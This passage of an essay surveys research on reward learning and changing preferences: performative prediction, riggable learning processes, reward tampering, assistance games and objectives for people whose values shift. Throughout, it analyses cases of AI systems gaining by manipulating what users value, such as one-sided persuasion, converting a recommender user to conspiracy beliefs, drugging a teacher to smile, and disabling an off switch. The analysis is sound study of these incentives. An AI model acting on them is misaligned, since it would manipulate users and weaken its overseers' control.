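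*Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and a quarter of a point more often for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 63.3 per cent is stable, because heads then come up 63.3 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 70 per cent. Heads then come up only 65 per cent of the time, but the average squared error is slightly smaller than for the stable forecast (0.230 against 0.232), because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which a stable prediction is worse than the optimal one by an arbitrarily large margin.

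Suppose a company publishes a forecast of what percentage of people will come to want a new product. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, people take little interest and 20 per cent come to want it. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, they become curious and 80 per cent do. In calculating the squared error, each person counts as 1 if they come to want the product and 0 if they do not.

| Forecast | People who come to want it | Gap | Average squared error |
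|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | none | 0.16 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | none | 0.16 |

Forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent are both perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Both are stable, and both are optimal because no forecast has an average squared error below 0.16. A company that began with a guess of 40 per cent and corrected it from the data would arrive at 20 and stay there, while one that began with 60 would arrive at 80, and each would have data confirming its forecast.

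Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction leads to a single stable prediction if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast. For squared error, it is enough that the outcome always moves by less than some fixed fraction of any change in the forecast. The product forecast breaks this condition because demand jumps at 50 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example where the jump goes the other way. If everyone wants the product after a forecast below 50 per cent and nobody wants it after a forecast of 50 per cent or more, no forecast is stable, and a company that kept correcting its forecast would alternate between 0 and 100 per cent for ever.

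Designers also cannot rely on a tie between the two accurate forecasts. If 90 per cent of people wanted the product after a high forecast, the accurate forecasts would be 20 and 90 per cent. Their average squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.09, so a system that minimised its error would publish 90. It would do so only because a population in which nearly everyone wants the same thing is easier to predict, regardless of whether people are better off wanting the product.

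Ana's assistant could be in the company's position. If it tells users like her that most people come to love living abroad, most of them may, and a year later its developers would find its forecasts accurate. They could measure the effect by withholding the forecast from some users at random and comparing how the two groups felt after a year. If 80 per cent of the users who heard the forecast were glad they had moved, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the developers would know that it had changed what people came to value, but they would still have to decide whether the assistant should give it.

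## How a learning machine can gain by steering what it learns

If Ana's assistant can affect what she comes to value, the way its designers score it determines whether it has a reason to do so. Suppose they score it by how well it serves the values it has attributed to her by the end. It can then score well by finding out what she wants and providing it, or by steering her towards something easier to provide. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a machine can gain by steering. They study machines that learn an objective while pursuing it, so any action may also change what the machine learns.

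### A child who can choose which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Each career has its own reward function, which here scores a whole course of events. The parent's answer selects one of these functions, and the child's goal is to score highly under it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that banking rewards come more easily, so the child will score 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function.

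Suppose first that the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either parent then gives the same answer, so the child can learn the answer but not influence it. The expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the expected score is still 5.5 whichever parent the child asks. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

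Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother brings 10 and asking the father brings 1. The child has nothing left to find out, and chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

To define the difference between these cases, let *h* be a complete history of the machine's actions and observations, and π the machine's policy. An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the machine might do, including, in the example, what each parent would say. The machine has a prior ξ over environments. A learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*) after each history, and e(*h*) is the average of the reward functions weighted by those probabilities.

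A learning process is **unriggable** if the expected result,

Σₕ P(*h* | π, ξ) e(*h*),

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point partway through. If the machine can change the expected result by changing its policy, the process is **riggable**.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if there is a rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

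P(*R* | *h*) = Σᵢ P(*R* | η, μᵢ) P(μᵢ | *h*, ξ).

In an uninfluenceable process, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the machine is in. Averaging over all histories leaves Σᵢ P(*R* | η, μᵢ) P(μᵢ | ξ), which does not contain the machine's policy π, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. CIRL has the same conservation of expected belief because θ is drawn before anyone acts.

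When the parents always agree, the rule η assigns the career they agree on, but no such rule exists when their answers are independent. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker function without knowing what the father would say, so η must assign the banker function to this environment. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of the doctor function, so η must also assign that function to the same environment, and it cannot assign both.

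The independent parents are therefore unriggable but influenceable. Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests comparing the two properties to medical treatments. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment that may help some patients and harm others but has an average effect of zero.

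### When the average is not enough

Effects that average out can still be useful to a machine. Armstrong and colleagues imagine one that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. The probability that it ends up with a reward for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the machine does better by making the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

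Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart has the same average reward function after every history, so it makes the same actions best. For the independent parents, it looks like this:

| What the parents would say | Reward function in the counterpart |
|---|---|
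| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

A child who hears "banker" from one parent thinks the other is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The average of those two rows is the banker function, as in the original process.

This result bears on whether learning needs a fixed fact, because it provides one wherever rigging is impossible. The fact is a mathematically constructed target that the machine's actions don't affect, but it may not be anything that anybody wants. If both parents favour banking, for example, the counterpart counts success as a doctor against the child, although neither parent suggested doing so.

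### Paying to change the target

A riggable learning process can lead a machine to choose an act that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues return to the example of the parents who are certain to disagree, and subtract 1 from the machine's reward if it asks the mother, whichever reward function applies.

| Action | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the answer selects | Score the child receives |
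|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher under both reward functions. But the child asks the mother and receives 9, because asking her also replaces a demanding standard with an easy one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. An assistant would do the same if it spent Ana's savings persuading her to want a life that is easy to arrange. She would be poorer whether she valued home or her career, but the assistant would score better. An earlier post, *why we want unbiased learning processes*, gives the same warning, using "biased" for what the 2020 paper calls "riggable".

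The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others in a way that preserves averages, without changing which evidence leads to which function.

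The proof constructs the replacements. Suppose a child who asks the mother learns the reward function R₁, and a child who asks the father learns R₂. R₁ gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and R₂ gives −1 and 0 for the same choices. Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. But a child who asks the mother is scored by R₁ and gets 1, while a child who asks the father is scored by R₂ and gets 0, so the child asks the mother. So whenever a machine can shift the expected result of its learning, some choice of rewards would make it give up reward to cause the shift. The theorem does not show that a particular riggable machine will ever face such rewards.

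### Needless questions and avoided answers

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated robot in a grid of twelve squares. The robot starts between a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. The father is one square away and the mother is two. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 0.1. The first parent the robot visits determines its reward function. Until then, it uses the average of the two functions.

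The researchers compared this standard learner with one whose target is what the mother would say if the robot went straight to her. They treated her answer as correct and trained each learner by trial and error, with 1,000 separate runs per set-up.

| What the parents would say | Learner with the fixed target | Standard learner, by its own measure | Standard learner, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
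| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent answers | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the learner with the fixed target reaches the money in one step. The standard learner takes five because it visits the mother first. It can already predict her answer, so the visit gives it no information, but its reward function changes only if it actually visits her.

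When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking either of them. Until it asks, half of its objective is still the banker function, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. After either parent's answer, it could gain only from the stethoscope, which is worth at most 1. It therefore takes the money, which is worth nothing by the correct standard, and its true score is −0.1.

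A high standard of proof does not prevent a machine from gaining by steering what it learns. *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes a machine that must find out which of two guards tells the truth and then give people whatever that guard says they want. It will accept the guard's answer once it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful. If it is 98 per cent sure and expects an answer that would be hard to act on, it does better to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard and force a different answer.

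When the parents' answers are independent, the standard learner visits the father because he is nearer, and expects to earn 5.2. When the parents agree, which is half the time, it does earn 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets only the penalty for three steps, −0.3. Its true average is therefore (5.2 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 2.45, about half what the longer trip to the mother would have earned.

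Armstrong and colleagues designed the grid to produce these failures, so it does not show how often they would occur in practical systems. The true scores also depend on counting the mother's answer as correct. If there were no fact about which parent was right, the robot that went to the father would not have lost anything, and 2.45 would not measure a failure. Even then, some rigging would be wasteful, because going straight to the money would score 0.4 more under both functions than making the needless trip to the mother.

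### What the rule η assumes

The rule η expresses the fixed-fact assumption exactly. For each way the world might be, it must give the right reward function, or at least a probability for each candidate, and it must not depend on the machine's actions. In an assistance game, θ serves this purpose. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify CIRL as "direct learning" because the machine aims at the intended reward function itself and treats what people tell it only as evidence.

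Everitt and colleagues prove that a direct learner can have only one reason to affect what people tell it, which is to make their answers more informative. The proof requires that what people say does not directly alter the state of the world, carry information about how the world works, or affect how rewarding anything is. If Ana's yes commits her to the post and so makes the move good for her, the last condition fails.

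Recent work on assistance games uses the same reasoning. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant has to work out the plan from what the player builds and corrects, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Training a chatbot on people's ratings can reward it for fooling the rater. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the assistant's score depends on the true reward, which is hidden from it.

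This is right when the player has a plan, as the player always does in their game. The program selects a house at the start and shows it to the player but not to the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* likewise samples the objective together with the starting state. But many people start building in Minecraft without a plan. If the assistant puts up a tower and the player then decides to make a castle, there was no hidden plan by which to judge whether the tower was a mistake.

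In this mathematics, an environment can specify how Ana would respond to each question the assistant might ask. An assistant that knew all her responses would be like the child who knows what each parent will say. It would still have no rule for deciding which of her possible answers counts.

Armstrong argues in *learning and manipulating learning* that nobody can derive such a rule from the observable facts without further assumptions. He thinks moral realists differ from him mainly in emphasis, since they regard good assumptions as obvious. For a hidden value, the assumption may well be obvious. If Ana already cares more about home, the answer that counts is the one she gives when she remembers and reports this accurately. For an open value, both of her possible answers may be honest and thoughtful, and a rule that favours one of them also favours one of the people she could become.

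A missing rule doesn't by itself make learning riggable. If Ana were equally likely to put home first after either question, the assistant could not shift the expected result, although its choice of question might still change the result for her. In the earlier example, the probability is 0.7 after one question and 0.3 after the other, so the assistant can shift the expected result by choosing which to ask.

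Having a rule also doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. An uninfluenceable process protects the target of learning, but whether it also protects people depends on what the target is. A commenter on the same post imagines a machine whose reward is the amount its human teacher smiles, and which cannot change this reward. Its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. Everitt and colleagues add that a machine seeking information about the right reward might interrogate people forcefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot can learn about the objective from other sources, it may have reason to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

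### Persuading Ana

In the earlier example, accepting the post was worth +10 or −8 to Ana with equal probability, and an open question from her assistant was worth 5, whether her answer revealed or determined what accepting was worth. Now suppose the assistant can also argue one-sidedly for the post, in which case she will accept with probability 0.9 whatever the facts are.

| What makes the move good or bad | Ask an open question | Persuade her |
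|---|---|---|
| A fixed fact that she knows | 5 | 0.9 |
| Her own answer | 5 | 9 |

If the move's value to her is already fixed, persuasion is a poor strategy. When the assistant tries to persuade her, she accepts nine times in ten, whether the move is good or bad for her. Moving is worth 1 on average, so persuasion is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than the 1 the assistant would get by accepting for her at once. Asking her an open question does better because her answer distinguishes the good case from the bad one, and persuasion removes that information.

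If her answer itself makes the move good or bad, persuasion destroys no such information. Persuasion makes her say yes nine times in ten, and each yes makes the move worth +10, for an average of 9. The assistant has the same objective as before and predicts the consequences correctly. Asking honestly was the better policy only because her answer was evidence about a fixed fact.

Suppose the assistant is unsure which case it is in, and gives credence *w* to the case where her answer determines what the move is worth. Persuasion then has an expected value of 9*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), while asking is worth 5 in both cases, so persuasion is the better choice when *w* is above about 0.51. Teaching an assistant that people often form their values by choosing, without changing anything else about it, could therefore give it a reason to manipulate people.

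A defender of the assistant might reply that a yes produced by pressure doesn't make a move good, since someone who was talked into going may not learn the language or make friends. If the move is worth less than about 5.6 after a persuaded yes, persuasion is worth less than 5 and the assistant should ask instead. This could often be true, but it depends on psychology and isn't guaranteed. People in the choice-blindness experiments sometimes adopted views they were tricked into defending, and a skilled persuader would try to produce a lasting commitment.

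Designers could instead tell the machine that answers obtained by manipulation don't count. That would work if they could say which influences are manipulative, but to say that, they would have to write part of the missing rule.

Even a fixed fact protects Ana only if the assistant interprets her answers correctly. If its designers gave it a rule that every yes proves the move is worth +10, persuasion would appear to be worth 9 in the fixed case too. An assistant that respected conservation of expected belief would discount a yes it had produced itself, but to do that it has to know how its influence affects her answers. Everitt and colleagues explain that the machine can't learn the link between answers and rewards from its own experience, because it never observes the true reward. Designers must specify it, and the usual assumption, that people choose better options more often, does not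 fit answers the machine has tampered with.

### What she would have wanted without the machine

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a written reward in an envelope. If a machine must maximise the reward that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its target. If it must maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one that is easy to maximise. Suppose instead that its target is the reward that somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had turned the machine on. The machine can still write its own reward, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been written.

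In general, designers choose a default policy π₀ that the machine does not optimise, and define the rule η by what the original learning process would have concluded under that policy:

P(*R* | η, μ) = Σₕ P(*h* | π₀, μ) P(*R* | *h*).

The grid learner with the fixed target was built this way, and its default was to go straight to the mother. Everitt and colleagues see a practical advantage in the method. If people form and revise their instructions in regular ways, the machine can learn those patterns and estimate what people would have said, so designers don't have to specify how answers relate to a true reward that nobody can observe.

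The designer still has to choose the default. For the child whose parents disagree, a default of asking the mother makes banking the right career, and a default of asking the father makes medicine right. Either default stops the child from rigging the result, because the designer has already decided it.

The obvious choice for Ana's assistant is an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened, including to her preferences, if the machine had done nothing. Like ideal reflection, it needs a starting date. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes between two such baselines for measuring a machine's side effects, one in which the machine does nothing from the start and one in which it does nothing from the previous step onwards. After two years with the assistant, a baseline from the start might describe an Ana who never applied for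 the post. With a baseline from the previous step, the assistant could flatter her today and treat the result as her natural view tomorrow. The same paper warns that inaction is not always safe either.

Suppose the designers settle on a baseline, and Ana would have been equally likely to decide for or against the post on her own. Her unaided decision now determines whether going is worth +10 or −8. Talking her into a yes does not change what she would have decided alone, so persuasion is worth 0.9 again and the remedy has removed the incentive to manipulate her.

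It may also remove the reason to consult her. Asking is still worth 9*q* − 4, but *q* is now the probability that her answer today matches the decision she would have made alone. If conversations with the assistant have changed her thinking so much that her answer is unrelated to that decision, *q* is 0.5 and asking is worth only 0.5. The assistant would do better to accept the post for her, which is worth 1, even if she now said no.

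A machine built this way has to disregard its good influence on people's values as well as its bad influence. Perhaps the assistant asked Ana a question that nobody else would have asked, and answering it led her to care about malaria research. She may consider this the best thing that happened to her all year, but the assistant would have to leave her new concern out of its objective because she would not have developed it without the machine. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine may ignore a real change to its instructions if people would not have made that change under the default policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that a baseline of this kind gives up on AI helping people to improve their preferences, and can still lead to unwanted influence.

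Armstrong and colleagues also expect that any learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to exclude rigging must work out a great deal in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's hope that people will keep correcting machines as they go along. The difficulty is greatest for open values, because designers would have to set the standard for correcting the assistant before Ana had worked out what she wanted from it.

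## Whose preferences count when preferences change

Ana's priorities may change while she works with her assistant, but θ is fixed in an assistance game. The obvious fix is to let θ change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. Carroll, Russell and colleagues built such a model. It lets designers represent a person whose preferences change, but they must then decide which of those preferences the machine should serve. Russell asked whether to help H2022, H2035 or an average of the two, and designers using the model answer that question by choosing a formula.

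### A reward parameter that moves

The model is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision-maker acts step by step in a world whose next state depends only on its current state and the latest action. A DR-MDP has a set of world states and a set Θ of reward parameters, as CIRL does, but only the machine acts. The transition rule gives the probabilities of each next state and each next θ, which can both depend on the current state, the current θ and the machine's action. For each θ, a reward function R_θ scores every possible step.

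Here θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards cannot reliably separate them. A policy is optimal for a particular θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps when the person no longer has that θ. The problem is **normatively ambiguous** if no policy is optimal for every θ that the person could come to have.

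This model describes Ana better than CIRL does, since her later θ can depend on which question the assistant asks her. But she still has a definite θ at every moment, so the model assigns her a full set of scores even before she has formed a view.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self.

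| Who gives the score | Conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

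Suppose the designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over two steps, converting him is worth −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone is worth 20. Over three steps, converting him is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth 30. Over ten, the totals are 800 and 100. Bob hates being converted, but his original preferences determine only the first step's score. He is then a contented conspiracy theorist, and his new preferences determine the score for every later step. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time use roughly this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

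Alternatively, the designers could score every step by Bob's initial preferences. Ten steps of conspiracy content are then worth −1,000, so the system does not convert him. But if someone else converted him before he first used the system, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later loses his new beliefs, it will convert him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences may not end the lock-in, because if the system has kept him converted, he will ask to stay that way.

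*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, reports a common intuition in recent work that alignment should respond to gradual changes in preferences rather than rely on a fixed snapshot. The risk of lock-in is a good reason to avoid a snapshot. But a system that serves whatever Bob currently wants thereby has a reason to change what he wants, so keeping up with his preferences is not enough.

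A designer who makes θ part of the world state and writes a single reward function that depends on it still has to choose whose preferences count. The function must give one number to showing Bob his first conspiracy video. That number could be −100, by the preferences Bob has when he sees it, or +100, by the preferences he has a moment later. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can turn any rule for scoring whole histories into an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function if the state records the history, but the designers must choose the rule first.

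They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

Bob presumably acquires false beliefs. Designers could ask what he would want if his beliefs were accurate, but they would need information that isn't in his scores, and they would already be deciding which of his states of mind to trust. The same test would not settle whether to nudge Diana, because she need not be mistaken about anything.

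Ordinary Bob's score of −100 may be too mild. To prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800. But if he may adjust his score to get the result he wants, converted Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

A machine that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

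An assistant that serves Derek's first preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores his life at −10 at every step. The change in his preferences comes with the life he asked for, and the assistant doesn't need it for its own purposes. The previous remedy for rigging, fixing the target of learning, would not protect him, because the target here never changes.

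The two rules fail in opposite cases. Scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment would convert Bob and leave Derek alone, whereas scoring everything by initial preferences would leave Bob alone and make Derek a poet. Initial preferences are also not always wiser. Carroll and colleagues mention a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, which the chatbot would encourage if it followed the user's initial preferences.

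### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give a machine. In the table, a "self" means the person with a particular θ.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the scores that each step's self gives to that step | Satisfaction at the time, whatever produced it | Converts Bob |
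| Final reward | The sum of all steps, as the last self scores them | Approval in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The sum of all steps, as the first self scores them | Carrying out the person's first wishes | Locks in a converted Bob; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The sum of all steps, as scored by the selves the person would have had without the machine | Serving the person's unaided development | Ignores improvements the machine could help with; makes Derek a poet |
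| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the development of θ unchanged | Satisfaction without influence | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The current self's score for the current step | Immediate satisfaction | Makes Derek a poet; shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The sum of all steps, as scored by one θ that the designers choose | Whatever that θ favours | Someone must choose the θ, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
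| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction, and that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another | Changes that no self would veto | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these resemble existing practice. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers, the answers have already affected the people rating them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward and suggest that it helps explain why chatbots flatter their users. They class Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, with the idealised self as judge.

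The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can go wrong or become too cautious, but not how often this would happen with real users. A slightly richer example uses Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, and assumes that players come to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys delivering onions has more chances to do what she likes. A robot with the real-time objective could therefore block the plates until a player who likes only serving soup gives up, starts delivering onions and comes to enjoy it. A robot with the initial objective could stop her from ever picking up an onion, even when that would help the team, because she might come to enjoy delivering them.

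### Why planning further ahead can make influence pay

Carroll and colleagues define a machine's influence by comparison with an inaction baseline, which is how θ would have developed had the machine done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently from that baseline. This includes side effects, so an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change what people wanted.

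Their Theorem 1 concerns a person with two possible reward functions. The machine can switch her from one to the other but not back, and no event is random. Suppose that after the switch, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step in the long run than any policy could earn without the switch. Then every optimal policy makes the switch if the machine plans far enough ahead.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a gain that keeps growing, so a large loss can delay the incentive to bring about the switch but cannot remove it. If the switch loses 1,000 points and raises the average by one point per step, it takes 1,000 steps to make up the loss. If it raises the average by only a hundredth of a point, it takes 100,000 steps.

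The theorem shows that the real-time objective gives a machine the same kind of reason to teach as to convert, with no distinction except how much reward follows. It doesn't show that the influence is bad. Teaching a child to read could satisfy the same condition, since it is slow and unwelcome at first and rewarding for decades.

Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that considers only the next step will show it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make its users addicted.

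It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long a user's whole session would last. It made each choice separately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

### Giving every possible self a veto

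The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a judge. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π passes this test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that R_θ is expected to give. From the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it cannot improve for any self without making it worse for another. It never has to compare one self's points with another's.

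A debate about "nudges", small changes to how governments present options, led to a similar test. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul and Sunstein objected that when a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, suggests requiring their approval before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues extend this to every self the person could become and to policies with many steps.

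Their best case for the test is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor could become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every possible Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The test does not rank the two, so the assistant picks one arbitrarily, and that choice determines which career Taylor takes up. If every possible Ana thought that going and staying were both better than endless hesitation, her assistant would be in the same position.

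For Bob and Diana, inaction is the only policy that passes. Converted Bob would object strongly to inaction, but his objection doesn't count because every policy is compared with inaction. Selves who never come to exist also have a veto. If the assistant could turn Ana into someone who despised foreign travel, that possible Ana could veto help with her language lessons, even if the assistant never intended to make that change. The more ways a machine could change someone, the fewer policies are likely to pass.

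Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment has to address which ways of influencing people's preferences are acceptable. The test avoids that question, so it is incomplete as an objective. It still has some value as a safety check. When only inaction passes, designers learn that they cannot help a person without favoring one of that person's selves over another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

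### How philosophers choose between selves

Philosophers have asked the same question about people who make their own decisions. Suppose, for example, that Ana's view of the post abroad would depend on whether she took it.

| Who gives the score | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 5 | 6 |
| Ana after going | 9 | 3 |
| Ana after staying | 2 | 7 |

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) discusses a similar choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle in Sweden, where each life would make you prefer it to the other. One theory is that the better life is the one you actually prefer. If Ana goes, going is better by 9 to 3, and if she stays, staying is better by 7 to 2, so whether she ought to go depends on whether she goes. In other cases, each choice would make you prefer the alternative. For example, someone might want to be single if married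 and married if single.

Bykvist objects that nobody can use a verdict that shifts in this way to decide what to do. Ana would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what was best, and then she would have nothing left to deliberate about. This objection relies on the disputed view that people cannot deliberate about an act while predicting it. In *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), Bykvist argues that a rule whose verdict depends on what someone does is not in itself paradoxical. Such a rule is still a poor instruction for a machine, because an assistant told to do whatever Ana will prefer afterwards could justify either choice on the grounds that she would come to prefer it once it was made.

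Bykvist's own answer is that each self should judge only the life it leads. Ana would score her life at 9 if she went and 7 if she stayed, so going is better for her whichever she does. But this view comes close to real-time reward and seems to favour converting Bob. Bykvist could resist that conclusion, because the theory counts only desires that are already rational, autonomous and authentic. A designer who adopted the theory would first need a way to recognise such desires.

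Real-time reward can also favour an option that every self ranks lower. Carroll and colleagues describe a person whose ordinary self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but real-time reward favours influence because it compares the influenced self's 20 for influence with the ordinary self's 5 for inaction. Carroll and colleagues take this as evidence against real-time reward. Bykvist accepts the parallel result for whole lives. He thinks a life someone would love can be better for her than one she would feel neutral about, even if she would prefer the neutral life whichever of the two she led. The disagreement depends partly on whether a score of 20 means the same for both selves, and a machine that learned each self's scores separately might have no evidence that it does.

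Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the idea to periods within one life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, replies that the idea seems right only because many attitudes to other times are not really about those times. A young woman who loves grapes, and knows she will dislike them when she is old, probably just wants some now and doesn't care whether her older self gets any. But if she does care how her older self lives, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that when asking how well off she is today. Ordinary Bob's −100 reflects this second kind of attitude, since he objects even to content he would see after converting. On Moreno's view, a designer should find out which kind of attitude a person has before letting her later self overrule it.

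Parfit drew a related distinction, which Bykvist uses, between desires we want satisfied only if we still have them and desires we want satisfied even if we lose them. Ana might want mountain walks next year only if she still enjoys walking. But she may want to remain someone who looks after her parents even if she stops caring about them. An assistant could ask her which kind each wish is. If her tastes changed, it could safely drop the first wish but not the second. Her answer would not settle what to do if she later sincerely rejected the ideal of looking after her parents.

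### Averaging the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values may change should treat herself as a group of selves with different values, all of which count in her decision. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and raises the same problem about emigrating. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) distinguishes the values a person has at one time from the overall values she should use to decide, which are a weighted average of her past, present and future values.

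If we ignore Ana's past selves and give weight *w* to Ana today and the rest to the Ana who would live each life, going is worth 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) and staying is worth 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*). With equal weights, going scores higher, 7 to 6.5. Staying scores higher if Ana today has more than two thirds of the weight. An assistant that knew all six scores exactly would still need a value for *w* to tell which option is better.

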